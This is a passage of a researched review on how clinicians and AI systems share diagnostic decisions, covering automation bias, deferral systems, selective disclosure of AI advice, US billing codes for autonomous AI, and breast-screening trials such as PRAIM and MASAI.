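This may be the ordinary effect of wrong information rather than automation bias, which means following a recommendation with too little checking because a machine made it. A physician who reads a wrong laboratory result will also make a worse diagnosis. To show automation bias, researchers could give some physicians the same wrong diagnosis from a senior colleague and see whether they rejected it more often, or measure whether physicians checked the evidence less when they had a model's diagnosis.

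Even an ideal physician would sometimes follow wrong advice, because she can't know in advance which advice is wrong. If correct advice raises physicians' scores by 5 points and wrong advice lowers them by 20, physicians gain on average as long as fewer than one answer in five is wrong. A study that deliberately supplies wrong advice can measure the harm that advice does, but to know whether physicians trust a model too much, a hospital also needs to know how often the model is wrong in practice.

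Wrong AI advice can be rare. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists diagnosed cases with and without AI. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 (2.3%) of the 5,264 readings done with AI. In 9.1% of the readings, a pathologist who had been wrong without the AI was right with it. Giving the pathologists the final say probably did little harm there, because they saw few wrong predictions that could mislead them. But clinicians who almost never see a mistake may stop looking for one.

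There is only weak evidence that explaining the AI's reasoning helps clinicians recognise bad advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

The same group of physicians can also trust AI too much in some cases and too little in others. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians who reviewed answers from a reasoning model trusted a wrong answer in 67 cases and distrusted a correct one in 37. Telling physicians to trust the model less would reduce the first number and probably increase the second.

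### An independent second opinion and a tiebreaker

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of mistake across ten datasets, with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. Two datasets cover skin cancer and two cover growths found during colonoscopy. The other six cover tasks such as detecting false headlines and fake videos. The AI was right in 77% of cases overall.

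When people's own answer differed from the AI's, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right and kept their own 80% of the time if it was wrong. For some datasets, the researchers had to estimate these rates by comparing a group that had advice with one that didn't. People in these studies had the final say, and they mostly used it to keep their first answer rather than defer to the AI.

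Berger and colleagues describe advice-taking with signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell good advice from bad from a general willingness to accept advice. Let H be the share of correct opposing advice that people accept and F the share of wrong opposing advice that they accept. The function z turns each share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Then:

- ability to discriminate = z(H) − z(F)
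- tendency to reject advice = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)].

With the average figures, H is 0.34 and F is 0.20. The ability to discriminate is about 0.43, where 0 would mean that people accept right and wrong advice equally often. The tendency to reject is about 0.63, where a positive number means that people are reluctant to change their minds. People can therefore tell right advice from wrong a little, but they reject most of both.

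Berger and colleagues propose a different procedure, the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands; if not, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. The two people only have to be good at the task itself, because neither has to judge whether the AI's advice is good.

The researchers simulated the procedure by combining the AI's answers with answers that people had given without advice, rather than carrying it out on new cases. The simulated procedure was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points on average. In the medical tasks, a hospital would gain most by having its best specialists break the ties.

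The disagreements help explain the gain. At the average rates that Berger and colleagues report, the person and the AI would disagree in about 340 of 1,000 cases. The AI would be right in 210 of these and wrong in 130.

| Who settles the disagreement | Right answers when the AI is right (210) | Right answers when the AI is wrong (130) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The advised person | 71 | 104 | 175 |
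| A second person as tiebreaker | 149 | 61 | 210 |
| Nobody: the AI's answer always stands | 210 | 0 | 210 |

The tiebreaker is less attached to the first person's answer, so she sides with a correct AI about twice as often. But she also sides with a wrong AI more often than not, because cases that mislead an AI tend to mislead people too. When the AI was wrong, the procedure was 11.89 points less accurate than people advised by the AI. If a hospital's model fails on a new scanner, for example, radiologists who are reluctant to change their answers would do better than this procedure.

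The last row is only rough arithmetic on averages, but it suggests that a tiebreaker does no better than always accepting the AI's answer in a disagreement. Berger and colleagues likewise found that where advised people did worse than the AI alone, their procedure narrowed the gap. Its main advantage over the AI alone may therefore be that a person has approved every answer. The procedure compares better with AI advice, and adding explanations to the advice did not change this much. Against AI that explained its answers, the procedure was clearly more accurate in 11 of 16 tests and clearly worse in three. All three involved detecting fake hotel reviews, a task on which unaided people were right only 51% of the time.

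The procedure also needs more people. A tiebreaker had to settle between 22% and 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, so 1,000 films would require between 1,220 and 1,490 readings, compared with 1,000 if the AI advises a single radiologist. This might suit breast screening in Britain, where two people already read each mammogram, but it is a poor fit for a hospital that bought the software because it was short of radiologists.

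It also limits the first radiologist's final say, because a colleague decides the case, and may overrule her, but only when she and the AI disagree. Another option is a majority vote among radiologists who have each seen the AI's advice. Chen and colleagues found that such a vote was more accurate than the AI alone, but it needs even more readings per case.

### Choosing when to show the advice

Selective disclosure keeps one person in charge of every decision and tries to spare her the advice that would mislead her. Giacchetta and colleagues train a policy to predict, for each case, whether she will do better with the model's output or without it. They call the difference the value of information:

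value of information = chance of error without advice − chance of error with advice.

The best policy shows advice only where this value is positive. If the organisation can show advice on only a certain share of cases, the policy shows it on those with the highest values. Suppose radiologists misread 20% of one kind of film without advice and 12% with it. Showing the advice then has a value of 0.08. On another kind of film, advice raises the error rate from 10% to 13%, so the value is −0.03 and the policy hides the advice even if showing it takes no extra time or money.

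This differs from the deferral rule, which compares the clinician with the model. Agarwal and colleagues' experiment showed that a model can be more accurate than a radiologist on some films and still give advice that makes her worse. It also differs from showing advice on the hardest cases, where people need help but the advice may not provide it. In tests on existing data about fraudulent emails, people were right 79% of the time without a model's prediction and 76% with it. A policy that showed the prediction on the most uncertain emails never did better than hiding it on all of them. The learned policy reached 81% when it could show the prediction on up to 30% of the emails.

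To train such a policy, researchers need answers on the same cases from people who saw the advice and people who didn't. The policy is based on what helps the average person, so it may hide advice from a radiologist who would have used it well. If its estimates are poor, it can also do worse than never showing advice, although Giacchetta and colleagues prove a limit on the loss that depends on the size of the estimation errors.

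Two user studies compared a learned policy that chose when to show AI advice with letting participants choose for themselves. Advice was available on at most 6 or 14 of each participant's 20 items. The policy did better on blurred photographs but not on emails, possibly because participants followed the email advice less often when they had not asked for it. If they had always adopted the prediction the policy showed them, their accuracy on emails would have been 85% instead of 82%. People seem to trust advice more when they have asked for it, so a hospital that controls when its radiologists see the AI's output may lose some of the benefit.

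None of the participants was making a medical decision. For chest X-rays, Agarwal and colleagues' results suggest a simple version of the policy, which is to show the AI's score when the AI is confident and hide it when the AI is uncertain. This may have a drawback. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding some predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall but led to more false negatives, where people missed something that was there. If the software hides a doubtful score for the faint shadow behind the woman's collarbone, a radiologist may take its absence as a sign that the film is normal.

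## Whether models hand over the right cases

Clinicians often misjudge when to follow a model's advice. In a deferral system, a component called the rejector makes that choice instead. It sends a film to a radiologist if she is more likely than the model to read it correctly. Patients benefit only if the rejector can estimate her accuracy on a film before she sees it, and she reads the films it sends her as well as she read those in its training data.

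### What the rejector has to tell apart

Nalisnick and colleagues study the calibration of this estimate, meaning how closely the stated confidence matches the actual frequency of being right. If a rejector gives radiologists a 79% chance of reading certain films correctly, and they read 79% correctly, the rejector is calibrated for that group of films. But the group may still be too broad for the estimate to be useful.

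Suppose 200 films show a faint shadow. Radiologists read 79% of them correctly, and the model reads 80% correctly, wherever the shadow lies. A rejector that treats the films as one group keeps them all for the model, which gets 160 right. But radiologists are right on 90% of the 100 films where the shadow lies behind the collarbone, and on only 68% of the 100 where it lies beside the heart. A rejector that separated the two kinds would defer the collarbone films to radiologists and keep the others, for 90 + 80 = 170 right answers. The 79% estimate was accurate for the whole group, but relying on it led to ten more errors.

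Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a calibrated rejector makes as few errors as possible if and only if its groups are fine enough to separate the films where the radiologist is the better choice from those where the model is. The rejector only has to determine which of the two is more likely to be right, not the radiologist's exact accuracy. They also recommend giving the rejector the model's output, which most deferral systems leave out.

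The task is harder when the clinician has more detailed knowledge. If her accuracy depends on many small features of a film, the rejector has to track all of them. Nalisnick and colleagues point out that a rejector that captured so much of her knowledge could eventually make her unnecessary, because it could supply the answers itself.

So far, the relevant details have been on the film. Suppose instead that the woman with the cough had pneumonia a month ago while travelling. No record mentions it, and a clinician would find out only by talking to her. Imagine 100 patients whose films and records look the same to the system, 40 of whom recently had pneumonia. A radiologist who learns about the pneumonia reads 95% of those 40 patients' films correctly, and 65% of the other 60. The model reads 80% correctly in each group.

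| Rule | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Keep every film | 80 |
| Defer every film | 77 |
| Defer only the patients who had pneumonia | 86 |

The rejector can't follow the best rule because nothing in its inputs distinguishes the 40 patients from the other 60. More training data would not help. Nalisnick and colleagues show that a rejector without access to a fact that separates the two groups avoids this loss only if that fact never changes whether the radiologist or the model is more likely to be right. If the radiologist were right on 85% of the other 60 films, for example, she would do better than the model on both groups, and the rejector could defer all 100.

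This is awkward for the theory of deferral, because one of the main reasons to defer to a clinician is that she knows things that aren't in the film or the record. A rejector can also help by finding films that the model reads badly, as CoDoC's did with mammograms. Nalisnick and colleagues' result limits how good a deferral system can be, but such a system may still do better than the clinician or the model alone.

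A hospital can reduce the loss by asking every patient about recent chest infections and giving the answers to the system, but this works only for facts that somebody thought to ask about. Nalisnick and colleagues suggest combining the person's and the model's answers when the person has a lot of extra information. But then a radiologist has to read every film, and the hospital loses the time savings that made deferral attractive.

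The results on deferral are theoretical and were not tested on people. They assume that the human and the model are both calibrated for some grouping of the cases. That assumption is generous, so the limits probably also apply to less reliable teams.

### Training data after the system is running

To learn where radiologists do better than the model, engineers need radiologists' readings of all kinds of images, including those the model will later handle alone. Leitão and colleagues illustrate the problem with online fraud, where a model handles most purchases and analysts review perhaps 5%. To train a rejector, a company would have to pay its analysts to judge many purchases they would normally never see.

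Hospitals start from a better position because radiologists have traditionally read every film, and the records already exist. Once the system is running, however, radiologists read only the films that the model defers, so the hospital gets no new human readings of the films that the model keeps. It can't tell whether its radiologists would now do better than the model on some of those, for instance because a new scanner has made the model less accurate. Leitão and colleagues conclude that engineers can't use the standard method to update a deferral system from its own records.

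Mozannar and Sontag proposed filling in missing human answers by predicting what the person would have answered. Leitão and colleagues object that this fails if the cases with human answers differ systematically from those without, as they do when a deferral system selects which cases go to the person. *L2CU* (2026), a paper on models that adapt to new users, cites a 2025 method designed for missing expert annotations.

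The true answer can also be missing. A company that blocks a purchase never learns whether it was fraudulent. If a model reports a woman's mammogram as normal, she will not have a biopsy, so a missed cancer may be found only at a later screening or when she develops symptoms.

A hospital could send radiologists a random sample of the films that the model would otherwise keep. If the model keeps 700 films a day, a 2% sample adds 14 readings a day, or about 5,100 a year. That workload is manageable, but if one film in 200 shows a cancer, a year's sample will contain only about 26 cancers. CoDoC's developers had the same number of cancers for one American dataset and found it hard to set reliable boundaries from so few.

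### How clinicians respond when a model holds back

Researchers usually estimate the benefit of deferral from old records, as CoDoC's developers did. This assumes that clinicians who know a model has deferred a case to them will judge it as they would without the model.

In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in an online study of 259 physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners from hospitals in nine American states. Each participant reviewed nine cases based on real patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. The cases included the patient's history, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. Participants rated how likely it was that each of three conditions was contributing (pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease), then chose treatments. A patient could have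 any combination of the three.

The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 participants to see all of a model's predictions and 134 to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of some of them. The researchers hand-picked the 28 predictions to replace, out of 135, and these had an average accuracy of 10%. This let them study how people reacted to deferral without depending on how well a particular system chose when to defer. Before continuing, participants who would see the message had to confirm they understood that the model might or might not have found the condition likely, and that they should make their own assessment.

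The table covers only the conditions to which those 28 predictions applied.

| | No AI | Mostly wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 64% | 53% | 58% |
| Patients without the condition diagnosed with it | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Patients with the condition whose diagnosis was missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |

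Withholding the bad predictions prevented most of the harm they did to diagnosis. The assumption behind the estimates from old records nearly holds for accuracy, since 64% is close to 66%, but the participants raised fewer false alarms and missed more disease than they had without AI. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, reported in the abstract as an 18% relative increase, which could be due to chance. Missed treatments rose by 35% in relative terms, a statistically significant increase.

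Such a change can matter even if the total number of errors stays about the same. Among 500 patients with a condition and 500 without it, the rates in the table imply that clinicians without AI would miss 195 diagnoses and raise 135 false alarms, a total of 330 errors. If they knew that the model had withheld its prediction, they would miss 230 diagnoses and raise 105 false alarms, a total of 335. For a hospital that considered a missed diagnosis as bad as ten false alarms, the loss would rise from the equivalent of 2,085 false alarms to 2,405, an increase of about 15%.

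The message may not explain all of the increase in missed diagnoses. Everyone saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness or the presence of AI could have affected the later answers. Participants who saw the wrong predictions also missed more diagnoses than they had without AI, and the two randomised groups differed by only two percentage points.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest several reasons why a withheld prediction might affect clinicians. Some participants may have taken it as a sign that the condition was absent, despite the earlier check. They also still saw the model's predictions for the patient's other conditions, which may have made those conditions seem more likely. Participants rated cases as slightly harder when the model deferred (1.27 on a four-point scale, compared with 1.17 without AI). More training with the tool might reduce these effects.

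Participants always had the final say in this study, and the model withheld single predictions instead of handing over whole cases. In a full deferral system, a radiologist might infer even more from the handover, because she would know that the model had decided other films by itself but not this one.

A radiologist's accuracy may also depend on how many cases the system has already sent her. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) presents a deferral method that tracks workload and assumes that people improve as they warm up and decline as they tire. Late in a session, such a system may keep a difficult case that it would have deferred earlier. The paper's tests used simulated people, so before using the method, a hospital would have to measure how its own radiologists' accuracy changes over a shift.

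### When too many deferred cases are alike

A deferral system also changes the mix of cases that people see. Models tend to be less confident about classes with few training examples, so they hand over a larger share of those cases. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) measured this on chest X-rays, using a training set in which 3.2% of the images showed a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Three deferral methods that were allowed to hand over about 10% of all images handed over between 38% and 48% of those showing a pneumothorax.

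A hospital might want this, since films that show disease are often the ones that most need a radiologist. Most of her films would still show no pneumothorax if the condition were as rare among the test images as in training. In that case, 1,000 images would include 32 cases, and the system would defer between 12 and 16 of them, along with at least 84 images without it. Pneumothorax would go from 3% of her films to between 12% and 16%.

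Making one class rare in the training data produced much stronger imbalances. On photographs of galaxies, the rare class's share of the deferred images rose from 51% to 90% with a method that trains the model and the rejector together, and from 46% to 67% with a method that compares the model's confidence with an estimate of the human's errors.

Pesenti and colleagues then tested how a skewed set of cases affects people. They recruited 300 people online to classify 150 galaxies each as smooth or not smooth, and excluded those who had switched away from the task more than once, leaving 226. Some participants saw equal numbers of both kinds, while for the others 90% of the images were of one kind. Participants were not told during the task whether their answers were right.

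| Images shown | Accuracy on smooth galaxies | Accuracy on other galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| Half smooth | 72% | about 78% |
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% |
| 10% smooth | 79% | about 65% |

The two approximate figures follow from the paper's overall averages. Participants did worse on whichever kind was common. In the two skewed groups, 65% and 66% of all answers were right, compared with 75% in the balanced group. The statistical analysis of both kinds of galaxy together found no significant effect of the mix, because participants in the skewed groups did rather well on the rare kind.

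The researchers suspect a "test-taker's effect", which psychologists have studied in multiple-choice exams. After a run of identical answers, people start to expect a different one and may reject the right answer. In the skewed groups, participants who switched from one answer to the other were more often wrong after a longer run. This only weakly supports the explanation, because some of the pattern would appear without the effect. If 90% of the images are smooth, a long run is likely to consist of "smooth" answers, and a switch to "not smooth" is usually wrong whatever the participant expects.

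These results are hard to apply to radiologists. The participants had no special expertise, and they saw six examples of each kind of galaxy before they started, so they had some reason to expect equal numbers. Radiologists know that most of the diseases they look for are rare.

Earlier research on visual search also found the opposite error, in which people miss what they are looking for more often when 10% or fewer of the images contain it. Pesenti and colleagues cite studies that found this "prevalence effect" in airport security screening and in breast screening. By raising the share of films that show disease, a deferral system could therefore make radiologists better at finding it.

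The galaxy experiment is good evidence that people's accuracy can depend on which other cases they see. It doesn't show whether a radiologist's accuracy would rise or fall. A hospital could find out by putting the same films in both an ordinary reading list and a list of deferred films, then comparing the readings. Pesenti and colleagues recommend telling people that the cases they receive may be unevenly mixed.

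### Deferral with guidance

In a 2024 paper that Pesenti and colleagues discuss, Banerjee and colleagues criticized standard learning to defer because it gives clinicians no help with the cases they receive, which are often the hardest. Some evidence suggests that people don't mind. In a 2023 study by Hemmer and colleagues, people felt more capable and more satisfied working on cases that an AI had delegated to them than on randomly chosen ones, though radiologists who feel capable might still perform better with help.

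*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) proposes a system that can decide a case itself, send it to a radiologist, or send it to a radiologist with the model's prediction. It extends the usual deferral rule to these three options and picks the one with the best estimated chance of a right answer. If the model has a 70% chance of being right, a radiologist working alone 75%, and a radiologist who sees the prediction 72%, the system should send the case to the radiologist without the prediction.

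Their main test used a public collection of 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read with and without a model's predictions, apparently in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. Different radiologists had read different images, so the researchers pooled the readings and treated them as a single reader's.

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 91.9% |
| Model alone | 92.0% |
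| Radiologists with the model's predictions | 92.3% |
| Standard deferral | 92.0% |
| Deferral with guidance | 97.5% |

Guidance seems to make a large difference here. The system sent only 38% of cases to radiologists. Standard deferral did no better than the model alone, perhaps because the dataset was too small. On two larger datasets, deferral with guidance scored 98.8% and 96.9%, compared with 95.0% and 95.3% for standard deferral. But the researchers had to simulate the model's predictions and the guided readings, so those results depend on the strengths they built into the simulation.

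Sun and colleagues call the work the first evaluation of learning to defer on real medical images with human readings, although CoDoC's developers had already used clinicians' recorded readings. Here too, the system did not send any cases to a radiologist.

Another problem is that Sun and colleagues counted each possible finding on a film, such as fluid around the lungs or an enlarged heart, as a separate case. A rejector that received only the name of the finding also reached 97.5%. Such a rejector has to treat every film the same way, for example by always leaving one finding to the model and always sending another to a radiologist. If the deferred 38% of cases were the same few findings on every film, a radiologist would still have to open every film. The result is therefore better evidence for dividing the work by type of finding than for a system's ability to pick out the right films.

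Guidance also brings back the risk that clinicians will rely on wrong predictions. A deferral system tends to hand over cases on which the model does badly, so the predictions a radiologist sees on those cases are likely to be its least reliable. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, showing clinicians mostly wrong predictions lowered their diagnostic accuracy by 10 percentage points. The drop was 6 points for physicians and 21 for physician assistants and nurse practitioners, though the study was too small to test whether the groups differed. Sun and colleagues suggest that guidance could be especially useful at night, when a clinician from the right specialty may not be available. But the less specialised clinicians working then might also be the most easily misled by a wrong prediction.

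A good rejector would hide such predictions, but it could learn when to do so only from readings made both with and without the model's help. Showing the model's confidence may not solve the problem either. Nalisnick and colleagues cite two studies in which better-calibrated confidence scores did not improve people's decisions. One theoretical explanation is that the score must also be calibrated with respect to the person's own confidence, which reflects information the model doesn't have.

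The clinician's first answer could supply some of that information. Giacchetta and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Noti and Chen on predicting risk among defendants awaiting trial. Participants first made their own estimate, and a learned policy then showed them an algorithm's score only if the score was likely to be more accurate than that estimate. This led to better predictions than always showing the score.

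A radiologist could similarly record her reading of a deferred film before the system chose whether to show its prediction. If she had talked to the patient, her reading would reflect what she learned. She might still ignore a good prediction, as many veterinary radiologists did in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment after recording an answer. Her knowledge also couldn't help with the films the model had already kept.

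### Language-model agents that ask for help

A language model working as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps, may have to decide when to involve a person. In *Who Takes the Lead?*, a model and a person each controlled a figure in a maze, and on every turn the model either moved its own figure or gave the move to the person. GPT 5.6 Sol gave the person the first move in 82.5% of games where the person had the shorter route, and in none of the others. Command R, which completed only 22% of mazes by itself, was not selective in this way. The result is encouraging for stronger models, but the model could see both routes on the map, and the human players were four of the paper's authors. Models seem to find it harder to recognise that they lack a fact they need. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tested this on software and database tasks in which models could ask a person questions.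 Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, asked between four and five questions per task. Its questions had 40% precision and 49% recall, meaning roughly that fewer than half were useful and about half of the missing information never came up. Even with three attempts, it solved only 24% of the tasks. GPT 5.3 Codex asked at most 1.5 questions per task on average. Neither study involved medicine, and newer models may do better. But an agent reporting on the woman's X-ray would face the harder problem of recognising a missing fact, because nothing on the film indicates that someone should ask her about pneumonia.

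## Where clinical services have placed the decision

Some clinical services already let software decide certain cases or control how many clinicians look at each case. A product's label is a poor guide to its role. "Autonomous" software may still need a doctor's approval before anything happens to the patient, and in a large German study of a "decision referral" system, radiologists still made the decision on every mammogram.

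### The American billing codes

Doctors in the United States bill with codes from Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), which the American Medical Association (AMA) maintains. An appendix sorts AI services into three classes: assistive, augmentative and autonomous. According to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, the code set had one AI code in 2021, and the CPT Editorial Panel has now accepted 43. The panel revised the definitions in May 2026, partly because doctors wanted to know when they had to interpret the software's output and when it could stand alone.

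The table summarises the current definitions in AMA's *CPT Appendix S*.

| Class | What the software produces | What the physician does |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Relevant data, without a new measure or a conclusion | Interprets the data and writes the report |
| Augmentative | A new measure, such as a risk score, without a conclusion | Uses the measure in her own assessment |
| Autonomous, Level I | A recommended diagnosis or treatment | Accepts or rejects it |
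| Autonomous, Level II | A recommendation that will go ahead unless someone stops it | Can stop it before it takes effect |
| Autonomous, Level III | Treatment or other management that starts automatically | Reviews how well it is working and can intervene |

Within the autonomous class, who has decision authority depends on the level. At Level I, nothing happens until a physician agrees, so she is "in the loop" in Baum and Laux's terms. At Levels II and III, the action goes ahead if she does nothing, which puts her "on the loop". "Autonomous" here means only that the software reaches its conclusion without a physician taking part at the time, and she may still have to agree before it takes effect.

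The boundary between assistive and augmentative software matters less here because the radiologist decides in both cases. Software that only draws a box around the shadow on the woman's chest X-ray would probably be assistive. Adding a score of 0.62 might make it augmentative, because the AMA counts a score as a new measure, although it also lets assistive software use phrases such as "likelihood of". AMA's *Appendix S* (2025), the previous edition, required a physician's interpretation and report for both classes. The revised text repeats that requirement only for assistive software and says that a physician's work with an augmentative measure is usually part of a service she already bills for, such as a consultation.

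The taxonomy has no class for deferral. It classifies types of output, whereas a deferral system reports on some films and passes others to a radiologist. A class also doesn't show how many patients have results that no clinician sees. A service could also use a risk score to decide how many radiologists read each film, and the definitions don't specify who should control that decision.

### Decision referral in breast screening

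Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, although fewer than one woman in 100 turns out to have cancer. Software that recognised the clearly normal mammograms could save much of this work.

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) proposed decision referral, in which the software acts on its own assessment when it is very certain and refers the other mammograms to a radiologist. Like the confidence rule for deferral, this method depends on the model's certainty and does not estimate how well a radiologist would read the same mammogram. In a test on old records, the software and radiologists together found 89.7% of cancers and correctly cleared 93.8% of women without cancer, and the software could have handled 60.7% of the mammograms automatically, according to Hospital Healthcare.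 Several of the researchers worked for Vara, the German company that makes the software.

Vara's product then went into use in Germany's national screening programme, but with a different division of authority. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of PRAIM, a study of this use that covered 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023.

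In the German programme, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. PRAIM kept this procedure. Radiologists who chose to use Vara's viewer received two kinds of help:

- The software tagged the least suspicious mammograms, about 59% of those in the AI group, as "normal" in the reading list.
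- For the most suspicious 1.5%, it waited for the radiologist's own reading. If she called the mammogram unsuspicious, an alert marked the worrying area and prompted her to reconsider. Eisemann and colleagues call this the safety net.

The software gave no assessment of the remaining mammograms. The radiologists could overrule both the tag and the alert, so PRAIM tested AI-assisted decision-making, even though the paper describes it as decision referral.

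The safety net resembles the second-opinion workflow that Fogliato and colleagues tested on veterinary radiologists, who changed very few of their answers. The German radiologists were more willing to reconsider, and accepted the alert on 1,077 of the 2,233 mammograms where they saw it (48%). These changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about an eighth of all the cancers in the AI group. An alert shown only on the most suspicious mammograms may be harder to dismiss than a list of 33 findings on every image, and the German radiologists' decisions affected real patients. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts pointed to a cancer.

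After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6%. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group. Subtracting the cancers leaves about 31 false alarms per 1,000 with AI and 33 without it.

The adjustment matters a great deal because radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each mammogram. Some used it to read the mammograms tagged "normal", then switched to their usual software for the rest, where cancer was more common. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving most weight to mammograms that were about as likely to be read with the viewer as without it, given the two radiologists and the AI's prediction. Before the correction, the recall rate was 44.5 per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 without. Several further checks, which a randomised trial would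 not have needed, supported the corrected figures.

More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts. Its detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. The rate for invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that could be due to chance. Some in-situ cancers would never have harmed the woman, so finding more of them can lead to needless treatment. A better test is whether fewer women develop symptoms of cancer between screening rounds. Eisemann and colleagues expected to need two to three years of follow-up to count these interval cancers.

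The radiologists had formal authority over every mammogram, but the "normal" tag seems to have affected how closely they looked. They spent a median of 16 seconds on a tagged mammogram and 30 seconds on one without a tag or an alert. Part of that difference is expected because clearly normal mammograms are quicker to read. Eisemann and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the tag may help reduce recalls through automation bias, because radiologists are less likely to recall a woman whose mammogram the software has tagged as normal.

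Their figures allow a rough check of whether the "normal" tag led radiologists to overlook cancers. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 mammograms that the software classified as normal, or 13 per 100,000. In the control group, whose radiologists read without the AI viewer, they found 25 among 107,164, or 23 per 100,000. The lower rate in the AI group could mean that radiologists missed cancers because of the tag. But the numbers of cancers are small, and the radiologists chose which viewer to use. They also recalled women with "normal" mammograms slightly more often in the AI group (1.2% against 1.1%), which is hard to explain if they were simply accepting the tag without scrutiny.

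### The Swedish trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) gives stronger evidence because it randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI. It included 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022.

In the study that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, software called Transpara gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. The scale was set so that about a tenth of mammograms received each score. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they first read the mammogram without marks and then saw the areas the software had marked as suspicious.

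The radiologists were also told to recall women with the highest 1% of scores unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. A radiologist still made the decision, but the software's score made recall the default for these women.

In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, and the software's score determined whether a second did. If a mammogram showing a small cancer received a low score and the first radiologist missed the cancer, no second radiologist would be there to catch it. The trial reduced this risk by allowing only radiologists with more than two years' experience in breast imaging to read alone.

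*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists detected 338 cancers among 53,043 women in the AI group and 262 among 52,872 in the control group, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000. False alarms were almost equal, at 772 and 765. The AI group required 61,248 readings, 44% fewer than the control group's 109,692. Most of the additional cancers (53 of 76) were invasive, unlike in PRAIM.

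The trial mainly tested whether interval cancers would increase when most women's mammograms no longer had a second reader. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit of 1.18 is just within the 20% increase that the researchers had decided in advance to accept. Because the confidence interval includes 1, the result does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers.

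Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group. This difference was statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence of benefit than it appears, because every cancer found at screening raises sensitivity, whether or not finding it helps the woman. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. Adding the cancers found at screening gives totals of roughly 420 with AI and 355 without it, although random assignment should have made the groups about equally likely to have cancer. Some of the 65 additional cancers may have counterparts in the control group that the next screening will find, and earlier detection could benefit the women who have them. Others may never have caused symptoms, and those women would have been better off without a diagnosis.

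MASAI tested the scores, the marks and the instruction about the top 1% together, so it can't show which of them produced the gain. All the readings took place at one hospital, with 16 radiologists and one make of mammography machine. Even so, MASAI showed what happens when radiologists know about the software and their workload actually changes, which CoDoC's tests on old records could not.

| | Decision referral (2022) | PRAIM | MASAI |
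|---|---|---|---|
| Does a radiologist read every mammogram? | No, only those the software refers | Yes, two do | Yes, one or two do |
| What does the software control? | The result when it is very certain | A "normal" tag and a late alert | Whether a second radiologist reads, and the default for the top 1% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, with and without AI | Not comparable (old records) | 6.7 and 5.7 | 6.4 and 5.0 |
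| False alarms per 1,000 women, with and without AI | Not comparable | About 31 and 33 | About 15 and 14 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women, with and without AI | Not measured | Awaiting follow-up | 1.55 and 1.76 |
| Workload | 60.7% of scans automatable | Faster reading of tagged mammograms | 44% fewer readings |

### Leaving normal mammograms unread

Neither PRAIM nor MASAI let software clear a woman by itself. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened in PRAIM if radiologists had never opened the mammograms tagged "normal". Readings would have fallen by 56.7%. Radiologists would still have found 16.7% more cancers than in the control group, and recalls would have fallen from 38.3 to 32.6 per 1,000 women.

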